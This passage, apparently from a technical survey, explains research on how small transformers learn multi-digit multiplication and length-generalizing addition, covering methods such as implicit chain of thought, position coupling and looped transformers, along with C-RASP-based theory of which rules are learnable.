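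Adding the products can be difficult even when a network has calculated each one correctly. In an example from *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a very small network split 983 × 43 into six simpler products and got all of them right. It then had to add them in one step and wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269.

### Removing the working during training

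*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training the same two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. The transformer wrote each answer starting with the units digit, so it could handle one carry at a time.

With standard training on only problems and answers, the network got about 81% of digits right but less than 1% of whole answers. Training it for longer didn't help, and a 12-layer network did no better.

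The other method, implicit chain of thought, trains a network on problems with written working, then gradually removes the working. For 12 × 34, the working would contain the partial products 48 and 360 and their running sum, 408. After each pass through the training data, the researchers removed another eight tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer remained. The network then got all 1,000 test problems right without writing any steps.

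Both networks had the same design, so two layers have enough capacity for this task. The first network failed because standard training didn't find parameters that worked.

### Storing and retrieving partial products

Bai and colleagues found that the successful network uses earlier tokens as storage. In the first layer, each attention head attends mainly to one digit from each number and uses the current position to store information about that pair. In the second layer, the heads retrieve the pairs needed for each answer digit from several positions. The researchers call this an attention tree because each answer digit depends on a few positions, which in turn depend on pairs of digits.

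To produce c_2, for example, the network needs the products a_2b_0, a_1b_1 and a_0b_2, as well as the carry from column 1. It stores the pairs as follows:

- at the position of b_0: a_2 and b_0
- at the position of b_2: a_1 and b_1, and a_0 and b_2
- at the position of c_0: a_1 and b_0, and a_0 and b_1

The last two pairs contribute to the carry. The product a_0b_0 also affects it slightly, but Bai and colleagues couldn't determine exactly how the network obtains that product.

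An attention head that divides its attention between two digits outputs a weighted average of their vectors, αA + (1 − α)B. The outputs for the 100 possible pairs form ten clusters, one for each value of the first digit, and every cluster contains the same ten-point pattern for the second. This structure is called a Minkowski sum. Each point identifies a pair of digits, but the network still has to compute their product.

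Near the output, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism. The even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits the other, and digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, are directly across from each other. This structure comes from Fourier features with periods 2, 5 and 10, the same periods that language models use for addition. The network with standard training has no obvious pattern of this kind.

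### The missing middle digits

With standard training, the network quickly learned c_0, c_1 and c_7, the two lowest digits and the highest, and later learned c_2. It never learned c_3 to c_6. Almost all the remaining error came from these four digits, so training kept adjusting the parameters to predict them better, but their loss stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network was stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to its parameters leads towards the right method.

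They tested this explanation by adding a second training goal, called an auxiliary loss. For each column, two attention heads in the second layer also had to predict the running total, s_k + r_{k−1}. If z_k is a head's prediction, the new loss is:

L = L_answer + λ × average of (z_k − (s_k + r_{k−1}))²

Here L_answer is the ordinary loss and λ sets the weight of the extra goal. With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without any written working. It learned the outer digits first and c_5 last, and it developed a similar attention tree.

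The repair is good evidence that the network lacked the running totals. But it gives the network the most important intermediate result for every column, so it isn't a general method for tasks whose intermediate steps are unknown.

The result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95%. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication, but the experiments covered only small networks that did not write out intermediate steps. When they wrote out the steps, the best models in Mohsenvand's test solved every multiplication problem, including those with 20-digit numbers.

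Even small networks can sometimes learn the middle digits from problems and answers alone. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit products, with extra examples that had many carries. It got 1% right when there were no spaces between digits. With spaces, three training runs reached 78%, 80% and 89%, although the network wrote the leading digit first.

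One plausible reason is that each space gives the network a position used only to prepare the next digit. Satariyan and colleagues found that the network represents the incoming carry there as an angle on a ring. When they copied the activity at that position from another problem, the digit in one middle column changed to match the other problem's carry in up to 84% of cases. The spaces could also help by giving the network more positions to compute with, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations. The network without spaces was trained only once, but the gap is so large that chance is an unlikely cause.

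The middle digits were again learned last, and most of the remaining errors there were off by one. This fits Bai and colleagues' results on which digits are hard, but it shows that the difficulty depends heavily on the format and training data.

### Multiplication on a grid

The usual explanation, which Bai and colleagues give, is that multiplication is hard because of long-range dependencies, meaning that a digit of the answer depends on digits far away in the text. Wei (2026) disputes this in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that the distance comes from writing the problem as a line and processing it in a fixed number of layers. On paper, long multiplication is laid out in two dimensions, and every step involves only neighbouring digits.

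Wei's version uses binary numbers. The cell in row i and column j of a grid starts with the product a_i × b_j, which is 0 or 1. Two local rules then apply at every step:

- **Diagonal movement:** each value outside the first column moves one row down and one column to the left. Since i + j stays the same, it reaches the first column in the row for its place value.
- **Carrying:** each cell in the first column keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the quotient to the cell below.

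The table shows the first column for 5 × 7, with the rows of the grid written from left to right.

| Step | 1s | 2s | 4s | 8s | 16s | 32s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After two steps, all the products have arrived. A carry then moves along the column until the result is 1 + 2 + 32 = 35.

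Wei trained a 321-parameter neural cellular automaton, a network that updates each cell using only that cell and its eight neighbours, to imitate these rules. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it got every test product right at lengths of up to 4,096 bits (about 1,230 decimal digits). Wei tested 50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths. All ten networks trained from different random starting points succeeded.

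Five other designs failed on the same grid when the numbers were longer than in training. Three transformers and a Mamba network, which processes a sequence in order, learned the individual steps perfectly but couldn't repeat them reliably on larger grids. The fifth processed each cell separately and couldn't move values between cells, so its failure is uninformative.

These results show that multiplication doesn't require any single step to connect distant digits. They are weaker evidence about whether a network can discover how to multiply. The grid already contains every partial product, and its layout determines where each one should go. During training, the network received the correct next grid after every step. Its input also indicated whether each value was odd or even, which makes binary carrying much easier. The network learned only to move, add and carry. Wei also tested only binary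 numbers, although decimal multiplication should work similarly with larger cell values.

The two papers are more compatible than Wei's title suggests. On the grid, information still has to travel from the lowest digits to the highest, but it does so over many steps, with more steps for longer numbers. A transformer that answers in a single pass per digit has a fixed number of layers and reads the problem as a one-dimensional sequence, so it faces the difficulty that Bai and colleagues describe. Wei accepts that such a network has this difficulty and denies only that it is inherent in multiplication.

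Wei's network may be exact, though random tests can't prove it. Under the correct rules, no cell exceeds 3, so only a few thousand neighbourhoods can occur in grids of any size. A computer could check the network's output on all of them, and if every output were right, the network would correctly multiply binary numbers of any length.

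## Adding numbers longer than those seen in training

A transformer that adds ten-digit numbers almost perfectly may fail on eleven-digit numbers. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sums of up to ten digits, using the best set-up they had found, and the transformers didn't generalize to longer sums. When the training sums had up to 40 digits, the same set-up generalized to sums of 100 digits.

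### Why longer numbers cause trouble

Each step of an addition requires finding the right two digits and adding them with the carry. The adding involves the same 200 possible cases at any length, but the positions of the two digits depend on how long the numbers are. Suppose both numbers have n digits and every number is written with its units digit first. When the network writes a digit of the answer, the digits it needs are n and 2n + 1 tokens back. These distances are 10 and 21 for ten-digit numbers, and 11 and 23 for eleven-digit numbers. A network trained on numbers of up to ten digits has never had to retrieve a digit from 23 tokens back.

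The errors fit this explanation. When Zhou and colleagues gave eleven-digit sums to networks trained on ten digits, the networks often used digits next to the ones they should have added. The researchers then wrote the matching digits side by side, so that 653 + 49 became 39, 54, 60. This only moved the errors to neighbouring places in the answer.

Longer sums also spread attention over more tokens. Attention exponentiates its scores and divides by their total, so every extra token takes a little weight from the right one. Consider a hypothetical attention head that scores the right digit 5 points above every other token. At the equals sign of a ten-digit sum, there are 22 tokens and the right digit gets 88% of the weight. In a 100-digit sum, there are 202 tokens and it gets only 42%. To keep the weight at 88%, the lead would have to grow to about 7.3 points, and training on short sums doesn't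 reward such a large lead.

### Reversed digits, index hints and randomized positions

The table shows how the main remedies present 653 + 49 = 702 to a network. The position numbers determine the position information given to each token.

| Method | How the sum is written | Position numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 653+49=702 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10 |
| Reversed digits | 356+94=207 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10 |
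| Index hints, with reversed digits | a3b5c6+a9b4c0=a2b0c7 | 1 to 20 |
| Randomized positions, with reversed digits | 356+94=207 | 2 5 9 14 15 23 28 31 40 46 |
| Abacus embeddings | 356+94=207 | 1 2 3 0 1 2 0 1 2 3 |
| Position coupling | 653+049=2070 | 6 7 8 9 6 7 8 9 8 7 6 5 |

Reversing the answer lets the network write the units first, as people do on paper. The text doesn't show the carry, but the network can compute it from the previous column. If that column's digits sum to 9, an answer digit of 0 means a carry came in and went on to the next column, while a 9 means there was no carry. Five tokens are therefore enough to compute each answer digit: the two digits of the current column, the two of the previous column and the last answer digit. A network that uses this rule finds long carry chains no harder than short ones, but a network won't necessarily learn it.

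Index hints are letters that mark the place value of each digit. The network only has to find the letter b to locate the digits for column b, however far back they are. But the hints make the text about twice as long, and the network has to write the letters as well as the digits.

*Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) introduced randomized positions. During training, the method numbers the positions in each text with an increasing series drawn at random from a much larger range. The network therefore trains on high position numbers even when the texts are short, and it can't rely on exact distances. Across 15 algorithmic tasks, this raised accuracy on longer inputs by 12.0% on average.

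Zhou and colleagues combined all three with a position method called FIRE, in which a small network adjusts each attention score according to the distance between two tokens, scaled by the later token's position in the text. They trained models on sums of up to 40 digits, and the best of ten runs got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. Earlier attempts had reached at most 1.5 times their training length. Without index hints, none of the position methods generalized to longer sums, even with reversed digits. With the digits in ordinary order, accuracy declined beyond 60 digits.

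### Giving matching digits the same position

In 2024, two groups independently encoded place value in the position numbers, which makes index hints unnecessary. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, restarted the position count at the beginning of every number, a method they called Abacus embeddings. When numbers are written units first, all units digits get position 1, all tens digits get position 2, and so on. During training, the count instead starts at a random value between 1 and 100, so that the higher position vectors get trained too.

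The networks trained on numbers of up to 20 digits. On longer problems, with numbers of up to 100 digits, a standard transformer with these embeddings averaged 92.9% accuracy over three runs. Because the starting value is at most 100 and answers have at most 21 digits, training never covers positions above 120. A wider range of starting values would raise this limit but not remove it.

*Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea with a different layout. It keeps the two numbers in their ordinary order, adds zeros to make them equally long, and reverses only the answer. In the table, the units digits 3, 9 and 2 all have position 8. Single-layer networks trained on up to 30 digits got more than 95% of 200-digit sums right in the median run. They couldn't go further because their position numbers allowed at most 200 digits.

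Both Zhou and colleagues and Cho and colleagues varied the training length.

| Longest training sum | Length reached with FIRE and index hints | Length reached with position coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 | 70 |
| 20 digits | 25 | 135 |
| 30 digits | 45 | 200 (the limit) |
| 40 digits | 100 | 200 (the limit) |

Position coupling works with much shorter training sums, which supports the view that finding the right digits is the main obstacle. But shared positions don't work without varied training data. Shintani trained very small networks on two-digit sums in one fixed layout, and they failed when the sums had an extra zero, even with simplified versions of these position methods. Two of the methods raised the share of correct next characters from 20% to 33% and 36%. The networks in the table had trained on every length up to the maximum, so they could learn from many layouts that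 only place value matters.

### Dependence on the random seed

Random seeds determine a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Zhou and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their starting parameters. All ten fitted the training data and added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. McLeish and colleagues describe it as ranging from near-perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90 digits.

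In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues combined three sets of starting parameters with five data orders. Data order alone made a large difference to accuracy on long sums, though some starting parameters did well with nearly any order. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during a single run, while accuracy on short sums stayed perfect. A network with ten times as many parameters varied just as much, and stronger weight decay helped only slightly.

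The training sums evidently don't determine how a network handles longer ones. Many sets of parameters give the right answer at every length up to 40, and nothing in training favors the ones that also work at 100. The "more than 98%" figure therefore describes the network that happened to do best out of ten, and no one could have identified it by testing only short sums.

The other studies reported averages or medians, which are more informative, but the position coupling results have a milder version of the same problem. In the runs that compared training lengths, Cho and colleagues chose to report the version of each network that had the lowest loss on 200-digit sums, which were longer than any it had trained on.

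### Adding many numbers at once

With more than two numbers, the network has to find more digits for each column. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, avoided this by having the network write a running total after each number. For 57 + 48 + 96 the text becomes:

057+048+096=000>750>501>102

The totals are written with their digits reversed, so they stand for 0, 57, 105 and 201. Every token gets two position numbers. One gives its place value, as before, and the other shows which number it belongs to. The third number, 096, shares this second position number with 105, the total it is added to, so each step is an ordinary sum of two numbers.

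The networks trained on sums of up to ten numbers, each with up to ten digits. In tests with up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits, a network with two layers and two attention heads per layer got at least 90.0% of sums right at every combination of count and length, in the median of six runs. A larger network, with six layers and eight heads per layer, got at least 67.8%. The largest problems require 1,023 correct tokens in a row, so 90% accuracy on them would mean about one error in 10,000 tokens. Two other position methods, used with the same running totals, failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits.

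Running totals also changed the attention patterns as intended. Each head concentrated on one or two tokens, however many numbers were being added, whereas a network adding eleven numbers without running totals spread its attention over eleven places at once. The same approach worked less well for multiplication. Networks trained on numbers of up to ten digits got at least 78.55% of answers right when multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 digits.

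### The Neural GPU

Better position information helps a network find the right digits, but a standard transformer still does the same amount of computation for each token however long the sum is. The Neural GPU, introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015), takes more steps on longer inputs. It places the whole problem in a grid of vectors and updates each cell using its neighbours. For a problem with n symbols, it repeats this update n times with the same parameters, so information can travel from one end to the other.

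Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on binary numbers of up to 20 bits. It then added and multiplied numbers of up to 2,000 bits, 100 times the training length, without a single error in their tests. No transformer had come close by late 2026, when Papazov and colleagues reported that methods for extending transformers to longer inputs reached two to seven times the training length. But the Neural GPU result came from a search over 729 training runs, of which usually only a few worked at 2,000 bits. Price and colleagues later trained the model on 13 tasks with 15 seeds each. Their larger versions fitted the training data in 99–100% of runs but passed 99% accuracy on longer inputs in only 53%.

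The perfect score also depended on testing with random problems, which almost never contain the long carries that the models trained by Price and colleagues got wrong. In binary, a column passes a carry along if its two bits sum to 1. This happens half the time in random problems, so the chance of a carry travelling k places is about 2^-k. Random training and test problems will therefore not reveal a failure to carry more than about 20 bits.

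One Neural GPU was nearly perfect on random decimal multiplication problems of up to 100 digits and got 2 × 2 right, but it could fail on 000…002 × 000…002, the same problem with many leading zeros. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025) reports a similar gap. The model handled random binary numbers of up to at least 2,000 digits, but when the numbers were made of one repeated digit, it reached at most 20 digits for addition and 8 for multiplication.

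### Looped and universal transformers

A looped transformer applies the same layer, or block of layers, several times. McLeish and colleagues combined loops with Abacus embeddings and input injection, which feeds a copy of the original problem into every layer. Accuracy on the longer sums rose from 92.9% to 99.1%, removing 87% of the errors. The comparison kept total depth at 16 layers, so the loops didn't give the network extra steps. Reusing the same parameters probably helps because it favours learning one rule that works at every step over a different method for each layer.

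Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, went further by making the number of repeats depend on the problem. Their network evaluates fully parenthesized expressions, such as ((2 + 3) * 4) modulo 10. It finds the deepest parentheses by adding 1 for each opening parenthesis and subtracting 1 for each closing one. On the first pass it replaces (2 + 3) with 5. On the second it replaces (5 * 4) with 0, the last digit of 20, then stops because no parentheses remain. Attention works separately inside each innermost pair of parentheses, so a longer expression doesn't dilute it.

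This network started from random parameters and trained on expressions with one or two levels of brackets. It then solved all 100 test problems at each depth from 3 to 30, including modular-arithmetic expressions of up to 18,085 tokens. It was just as accurate on Boolean expressions, which combine true and false values with "and", "or" and "not". Training succeeded with all ten random seeds on modular arithmetic and with nine of ten on Boolean expressions. The networks were tiny, with 924 and 280 parameters.

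Ordinary looped transformers had the same training and were also given the depth of each problem. On modular arithmetic at depth 3, they got between 10% and 23% right, where guessing would give 10%. This comparison is a little weak because only one of five seeds for each position method learned the training problems well enough to be included. On Boolean expressions, most seeds learned the training problems, but accuracy still fell to between 50% and 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

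The model's success depends on how well its design fits the task. The parentheses show the order of the calculation, and the network has a built-in mechanism for counting them. Every result inside a pair of parentheses is a single digit, so nothing like a carry passes from one pair to another. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't directly support long addition, where a carry has to move through the whole number.

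### Training on the network's own answers

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues extended the training data of a standard transformer with no position encoding. Their method works because a network trained on sums of up to n digits often gets most sums of n + 1 digits right. They first trained the network on two million correct sums of up to 16 digits, written with the units digit first. In each later round, the network answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, then trained on its own answers as if they were correct. It ended up nearly perfect on 100-digit sums.

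With digits in ordinary order, the same procedure collapsed after a few rounds. Wrong answers in one round made the network worse at the next length, where it produced more wrong answers. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. Many of the wrong answers were too short, so the researchers discarded any answer clearly shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, a network that began with sums of up to ten digits stayed above 98% accuracy for lengths up to 70.

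Multiplication needed a stronger filter, even though the network wrote out its steps. Lee and colleagues trained five networks in parallel and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. For products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, this raised the share of correct training answers from 31% to 93.3%. With this filter and the length filter combined, the networks progressed from multiplying five-digit numbers to multiplying nine-digit numbers almost perfectly. Without any filter, they got 13.7% of six-digit multiplications right after seven rounds.

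A network can tolerate a fair number of wrong training examples, and can tolerate more in later rounds, but it doesn't correct them. Accuracy on 19-digit sums that the network had answered wrongly and then trained on fell further as the rounds continued.

This is a serious obstacle to exactness, because an error that all five networks share passes both filters and becomes part of the training data. The problems are also random, so some kinds of error would rarely come up. Among 50,000 random 100-digit sums, there is only about a 4% chance that any contains eight columns in a row that each sum to 9. The network therefore learns almost nothing about long carry chains from the data it generates.

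### Random sums and hard cases

All the transformer accuracies for addition in this section come from tests on random numbers. Zhou and colleagues tested 1,000 sums at each length, and 1,000 random 100-digit sums have only about an 8% chance of including a chain of six columns in which the two digits add up to 9. A network that got every sum with such a chain wrong would probably have got the same score.

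Whether a network is likely to fail on long carry chains depends on the order in which it writes the digits. If it writes the units first, the previous column is enough to determine each carry, so long chains need not be harder. Zhou and colleagues found that errors were about as common without a carry as with one, and that more than 90% of the wrong 100-digit answers had just one wrong digit, once they excluded two runs that had failed almost completely. This looks more like occasional slips in a sound procedure than a failure to carry. The evidence is indirect, but a test on long carry chains would be easy to run.

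There is more reason to doubt that a network has learned exact addition if it writes the leading digit first, because very few random training problems have a leading digit that depends on a distant column. Lee and colleagues report 98% accuracy at 70 digits in ordinary order, but a network could reach that score while failing on nearly all long carry chains.

Random tests are more convincing for the universal transformer on modular arithmetic. However deep the expression, each bracket contains two digits and either a plus or a times sign, which allows only 200 different problems. Long random expressions include all of these many times, so no rare case like a long carry chain goes untested. Among networks that add or multiply long numbers, the controllers that Papazov and colleagues trained on step-by-step traces did pass tests with repeated digits, at lengths far beyond their training examples.

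## What theory says about learning a rule for every length

Experiments can test only finitely many sums, so they can't show that a network adds correctly at every length. Theory can cover all lengths at once, but it has to keep three questions apart:

- whether a transformer can represent the rule, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the right answer at every length
- whether examples up to some length determine the rule, or whether other rules fit them equally well
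- whether gradient training, which changes the parameters in small steps, finds the right setting

The two-layer transformer that Bai and colleagues studied could represent four-digit multiplication, but standard training didn't find parameters that do so. Training data can also be insufficient to determine the rule. If the made-up adder's window covers twelve columns, no collection of sums of up to twelve digits can distinguish it from exact addition.

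### Short programs for transformers

RASP is a programming language whose programs can run on a transformer. Each line either does a calculation separately at every position or imitates an attention step. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) introduced a restricted version, RASP-L, which leaves out operations that would need different parameters at different lengths. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or step from one to the next, but it can't do arithmetic on them, such as halving a position to find the middle of a text.

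The RASP-Generalization Conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, a simple RASP-L program describes the solution, and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only at the training lengths. This is a prediction about behaviour, not a claim that the trained network contains the program.

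The conjecture fitted all seven tasks the researchers tried. Counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol and copying a text without repeated symbols all have short programs, and transformers generalized well on them. The researchers found no simple program for addition, for copying a text with repeated symbols, or for parity, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s. On addition and parity, the networks did no better than chance once the problems were five tokens longer than in training.

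Ordinary addition is awkward in RASP-L because the program has to calculate where the matching digits are and pass carries from the end of the text towards the beginning. Index hints and reversed digits remove these two obstacles. Zhou and colleagues also tested networks on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry chain, which the 2024 studies of long addition did not do. In most of their 20 runs, networks given hints and reversed digits got these sums right once the training sums had more than 40 digits. Networks given hints and ordinary digit order generalized on random sums but not on those with the longest carry chain.

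They then changed the training data so that carry chains of every length were equally common. With this data, networks that wrote the leading digit first began to generalize on the hardest sums too. This is good evidence that random training sums had allowed the networks to learn a shortcut that uses only a few columns.

### A language of counting

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that no RASP-L program solves a given task. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a more precise language called C-RASP. A C-RASP program can check which symbol is at a position, count the positions so far that have some property, add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". An extended version can also look back a fixed distance and use periodic information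 about positions, such as whether a position is odd or even.

A short program can decide whether a carry leaves the leading column of a sum. Suppose each symbol in its input gives the class of one column, starting with the leading one. The classes are 0, 1 and U (a sum of 9), as in the circuit that Quirke and colleagues found. A carry leaves the leading column if the first symbol other than U is a 1.

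1. Z(i) = the number of 0s up to position i
2. F(i) = true if position i holds a 1 and Z(i) = 0
3. N(i) = the number of positions up to i where F is true
4. Answer "carry" if N ≥ 1 at the last position

The table runs the program on 6,573 + 3,461.

| Column | Column sum | Class | Z | F | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 9 | U | 0 | false | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | U | 0 | false | 0 |
| Tens | 13 | 1 | 0 | true | 1 |
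| Units | 4 | 0 | 1 | false | 1 |

N ends at 1, so there is a carry, and the sum has a fifth digit (10,034). The program is exact however long the run of Us is. A network given the two numbers as text would still have to pair up their digits first.

### Where parity and addition fall

C-RASP can check whether a count equals a particular number or exceeds another count. Checking whether a count is even this way would require comparing it with 0, 2, 4 and so on without end. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can compute parity, even in the extended version.

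If the same column classes are instead read units first, the last symbol other than U decides whether there is a carry, because any 0 or 1 overrides everything before it. Huang and colleagues proved that C-RASP can't recognize strings of a, b and e in which the last letter other than e is b. This is the carry problem with a, b and e in place of 0, 1 and U. A network that writes its answer units first avoids this problem because it only has to look back one column.

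A finite-state machine reads symbols one by one and moves between a fixed number of states. A classical theorem shows that every such machine can be built from two kinds of basic component, flip-flops and finite groups. A carry is a flip-flop, which keeps its value until a new one replaces it. Parity is the simplest non-trivial finite group, where a second 1 undoes the first. C-RASP can express neither component, but it can express some other finite-state tasks. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for which tasks it can express.

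They also trained transformers on 125 finite-state tasks, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths on tasks with a C-RASP program and dropped quickly on the others. They reported the best run for each task and chose the settings by accuracy on the longest strings, so these results show what training can achieve rather than its typical outcome.

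Whole sums fall outside C-RASP for another reason. Huang and colleagues imagine cutting a text in half and sending a message from the first half to the second. For any task in C-RASP, a message of about C log n bits is enough, where n is the length and C is a constant. But if the first half is an n-digit number and the second number is 0, the answer is the first number, so the message has to carry all n digits, or about 3.3n bits, which is far more than C log n for large n.

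This argument doesn't depend on the order of the digits, which fits the finding that reversed digits alone weren't enough. It assumes a standard transformer with learned position vectors or none, so it doesn't cover position coupling. It also doesn't cover index hints with an unlimited supply of labels. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why such hints help. Loops are another way around the limit. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) shows that repeating a RASP-L step, with more repetitions for longer inputs, is enough for addition and parity.

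### Generalization beyond an unknown length

Huang and colleagues proved that an idealized learner eventually generalizes to longer inputs if C-RASP can express the rule. For each length n, the learner considers transformers that can read n symbols and match the rule on every input of up to n/2 symbols. It picks the simplest of these, or one nearly as simple. Simplicity depends on the number of layers and attention heads, the size and precision of the parameters, and how strongly distant positions interact. The theorem guarantees that once n exceeds some N₀, every transformer the learner picks is right on all inputs of up to n symbols.

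The proof works because a limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough to include all these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain. No such limit exists for addition. As the sums get longer, the simplest transformer that fits them has to keep growing in layers, precision or some other respect.

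The theorem doesn't specify how large N₀ is. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, asked whether such a length can be calculated in advance. They assumed very favourable conditions, in which the learner is given both the correct label for every string up to length N and an upper limit on the size of the program needed to describe the rule. Only finitely many programs are within that limit, so for some N the strings are enough to tell them all apart. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) had already given ways to calculate such an N for programs of depth one and some of depth two. A depth-two program counts the positions that have a property which itself depends on a count, as the carry program does.

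Yang and colleagues proved that, for C-RASP programs of depth two or more, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length N for every program size. The required length grows faster than any computable function of program size.

### From equations to strings

The proof uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. Yang and colleagues show how to turn any Diophantine equation into a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution and none if it doesn't.

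They first break the equation into steps of the form x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z. The number of times a letter occurs in a string gives the value of that variable. C-RASP can check the first two forms by comparing counts, but multiplication requires a special pattern. For 2 × 3 = 6, the string is:

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

The string has two x's, three y's and six z's, and the spaces are only for readability. The program uses the capital letters as markers to check that every block has the right size. At each y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's, and at each Y, the numbers of z's and Z's must be equal. The program joins the strings for all the steps with separators and checks that each variable has the same value throughout.

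If a sufficient N were computable, we could check every string up to length N to find out whether this program differs from one that accepts nothing, and therefore whether the equation has a solution. No algorithm can decide that for every equation, so no algorithm can compute N.

This theorem rules out only a general method for calculating how long the training strings have to be. It applies to the whole class of programs and doesn't show that any particular rule, such as addition, is unlearnable. For any given program size, some length of training string is sufficient, and a learner may find the right rule from much shorter strings.

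### Networks that round their numbers

Real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits. If a transformer also rounds inside its attention layers, it can count only up to some limit. Yang and colleagues proved that such transformers correspond to C-RASP programs without negative coefficients, such as the carry program. These programs can compare a count with a fixed number but not with another count.

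For this class, a sufficient length can be computed, and it grows exponentially with the size of the program. The bound can't be much lower. For example, a program that accepts strings with exactly a million a's needs only about 20 bits to store that number, but no string shorter than a million symbols distinguishes it from a program that accepts nothing.

A length bound that is exponential in the size of a large network is far too large to use in practice. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the strings a learner needs can be highly repetitive. They may be extremely long, but they have short descriptions, such as "a, repeated a million times", whose length grows only polynomially with the size of the program. This reduces the number of examples sufficient for learning from doubly exponential to exponential, both for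 this class and for C-RASP programs of depth one.

The same work explains why transformers fail to generalize on parity even when strings contain at most 2k a's, for moderate values such as k = 50. C-RASP can express this bounded version by checking whether the count is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 2k, so transformers should generalize. But Zetzsche and colleagues point out that the program's length grows in proportion to k, so the learner may need a number of examples exponential in k. A program that checks for more than k a's only has to store k itself, so a polynomial number is enough. In their experiments, transformers generalized almost perfectly on this counting task and failed on bounded parity. The theory gives only an upper limit on the number of examples needed, so it doesn't prove that bounded parity requires exponentially many.

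The hardest cases in addition, such as a long row of 9s plus 1, also have short descriptions, so developers could easily add them to the training data.

### A few long strings or many short ones

If developers can afford only a certain amount of training text, they have to choose between more examples and longer ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied this choice for transformers that round their numbers. With N random training strings of up to K symbols, they prove that the error rate on longer strings is, with high probability, at most proportional to:

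1 / (N × a), where a is the chance that at least C of K random events happen, each with probability 1/s

Here s is the number of symbols in the alphabet and C is a length threshold that depends on the networks. A wrong rule may become distinguishable from the right one only after a series of up to C changes, and each new random symbol brings the next change with probability at least 1/s. If K is below C, the theorem gives no guarantee. If K equals C, the learner may need about s^C times as many examples as it would with very long strings.

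For an alphabet of two symbols and C = 15, a is 1 in 32,768 when K = 15 but about 0.57 when K = 30. Doubling the length therefore reduces the required number of examples by a factor of almost 19,000. Any further increase in length would reduce it by less than half. An earlier result that Yang and colleagues cite fits this pattern. Models with up to 3 billion parameters couldn't add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit sums, but training on 30-digit sums allowed generalization to 60 digits. Extra data beyond a certain amount made little difference.

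Longer strings help only if they make the informative cases common. Going from 20 to 100 digits makes a chain of thirteen columns that each sum to 9 about eleven times as likely, but such a chain still occurs in fewer than one in 100 billion random sums.

### Whether gradient training finds the rule

All these guarantees assume a learner that fits its data perfectly, and most also assume that it searches for a simple solution. Gradient training might do neither. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large network with random starting parameters mixes many computations together, so training won't necessarily find a short program easily, even if one exists.

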